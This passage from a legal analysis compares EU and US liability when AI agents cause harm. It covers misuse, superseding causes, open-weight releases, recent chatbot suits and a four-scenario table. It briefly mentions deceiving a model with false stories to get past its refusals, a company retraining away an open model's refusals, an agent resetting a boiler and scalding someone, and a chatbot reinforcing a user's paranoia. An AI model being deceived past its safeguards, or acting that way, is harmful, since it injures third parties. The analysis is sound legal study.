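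*DeVries* is a decision on maritime law, so state courts don't have to follow it. If one did, the first condition would be a serious obstacle for the family, because a language model can do a great deal without a command line. A model that the producer sells as an agent, with instructions for connecting it to a command line, would come closer to meeting that condition. The second condition would also be difficult to meet if nobody had observed the capability, because the family would have to show that the producer had reason to know about the danger anyway.

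### Misuse and crime

In the United States, misuse of a product doesn't automatically free its manufacturer from liability. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that a manufacturer is not responsible for every misuse of its product, but that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Using an agent without proper limits seems an easily foreseeable misuse. Using a false story to bypass a model's safeguards is also foreseeable, since it worked in the 2025 espionage campaign.

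Harm from a deliberate crime is harder to attribute to the manufacturer, because a court may treat the crime as a superseding cause, an event that breaks the legal connection between an earlier failing and the harm. But under section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant remains liable if the likelihood of the third party's act is part of what made the defendant negligent. For example, a company that leaves out protection against hackers can't easily argue that hacking was a superseding cause.

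Claimants may struggle to hold a producer liable for a crime committed with its product. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, the appeals court treated the bombers' crime as a supervening cause, which relieved the fertiliser's manufacturer of liability. The court reasoned in part that few people could have turned the fertiliser into a bomb. A family suing over a capable AI agent could use the same reasoning to argue that a crime becomes easier to foresee as the model does more of the difficult work, because more people can then commit it.

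### Releasing weights without selling them

American products liability applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products. A university that publishes a model's parameters for research is probably not in that business, but a company that gives them away to attract customers might be. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it doesn't require a sale. In a negligence claim, the family could ask whether the university tested the model properly and whether a careful institution would have published it at all, given that it could never withdraw the copies.

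That claim would still be difficult, because the family would have to prove that the university was careless, and the university could point to the benefits of open research for people outside the university. An alteration by someone else could also defeat a negligence claim, as it did in *Robinson*. The result is similar in the EU, because the Directive doesn't cover the university but it is still subject to national negligence law.

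What counts as "commercial" is also uncertain in the EU. For the AI Act's open-source exemptions, the European Commission treats a model as monetised if it is free for academics but companies must pay, or if users can reach it only on a website with paid advertising. A court might use these examples when it applies the Directive. The Commission also accepts that an open-source licence may contain proportionate restrictions on uses that threaten public safety. A licence with such terms is therefore somewhat more likely to qualify as open source under the Directive too, though the Commission was interpreting a different law.

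### Suits already filed

According to Ramakrishnan, American courts are beginning to hear the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models. Besides *Garcia*, the examples include *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, all filed between August and November 2025. In each case, a user died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and the company being sued had built and operated the app.

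A suit filed in California in December 2025 is closer to the family's position, because the victim was not the chatbot's user. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself. The complaint concerns how the chatbot ordinarily talked to a vulnerable user, with no outside scaffold involved. The estate argues that OpenAI could have prevented the danger and that it cut its safety testing short.

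It is awkward for an American claimant to plead that a capability was unknown, because the claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable. Claimants therefore normally allege that the company knew or should have known about the danger. The defendant is more likely to argue, later in the case, that nobody could have known.

### One injury in four versions

To compare the two systems, suppose the agent also resets the controls of the family's boiler, and scalding water injures the grandmother. Both systems cover personal injury, so there is no dispute about the type of loss. (In the United States, lost photographs alone would be a harder claim. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries if a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.)

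In the first version, the customer uses a command line supplied by the producer to have the hosted model check their own network. The customer also raises the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Nobody has altered the model, and the producer sold the extra tokens. In the EU, the producer will probably be liable, since this use was foreseeable and the producer could still have changed the model. In the United States, *Robinson* doesn't help the producer, but the grandmother must still show carelessness or a defective design, and perhaps also that the model is a product.

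In the second version, an integrator sells a security scanner that connects the same model to another company's network tool. The integrator is the scanner's manufacturer under EU law and the most natural defendant in both the EU and the US. In the EU, the model's producer is jointly liable if the model itself was defective and the scanner's design wasn't to blame. An American court would be more inclined to treat the producer as a component supplier. The tool's maker is an unlikely defendant if the tool only carried out the agent's commands.

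In the third version, a company downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and sells the copy to the customer. In the EU, Article 8(2) makes the company a manufacturer on Hacker and Holweg's classification, even though it used very little compute. The original producer can argue that the defect arose after release. The retraining company is also the best company to sue in the United States, where *Robinson* strongly protects the original producer in New York, but less so in some other states. If a hobbyist had retrained the model and given the copy away, the Directive wouldn't apply to them, and the grandmother would need to prove negligence.

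In the fourth version, the customer wants to break in and lies to the hosted model to get past its refusals. The customer is liable in both systems but may have no money. Article 13 stops the producer from using the crime to reduce its liability, but people may not be entitled to expect a model that no determined criminal can deceive. Evidence that the producer had seen the same trick before and done nothing about it would help the grandmother a lot. It would also help in the United States, where the producer would otherwise argue that the crime was a superseding cause.

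| Version | Probable result in the EU | Confidence | Probable result in the US | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run | Producer liable | Fairly high | Producer liable if the risk was foreseeable | Medium |
| Third-party tool | Integrator liable | High | Integrator liable | Fairly high |
| | Producer also liable | Medium | Producer not liable as component supplier | Medium |
| Fine-tuned open-weight copy | Company that retrained it liable | Fairly high | Company that retrained it liable | Fairly high |
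| | Original producer not liable | Medium | Original producer not liable | Fairly high in New York, medium elsewhere |
| Deliberate criminal use | User liable | Very high | User liable | Very high |
| | Producer not liable | Low | Producer not liable | Medium |

These ratings are judgments by analogy, since no court has decided any of the four versions. They assume that the grandmother can trace the attack to the model and that the 2024 Directive applies.

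The amount the grandmother receives may differ even where the same parties are liable. Many American states have limited joint liability, so a defendant may owe only its own percentage of the loss. Suppose the loss in the fourth version is 300,000 dollars or euros, and an American jury assigns 90% of the responsibility to the criminal and 10% to the producer. In a state with purely several liability, the producer pays $30,000, and she has to seek the rest from the criminal, who may have no money. In the EU, the producer owes her the full €300,000 if the model was defective, and nothing under the Directive if it wasn't.
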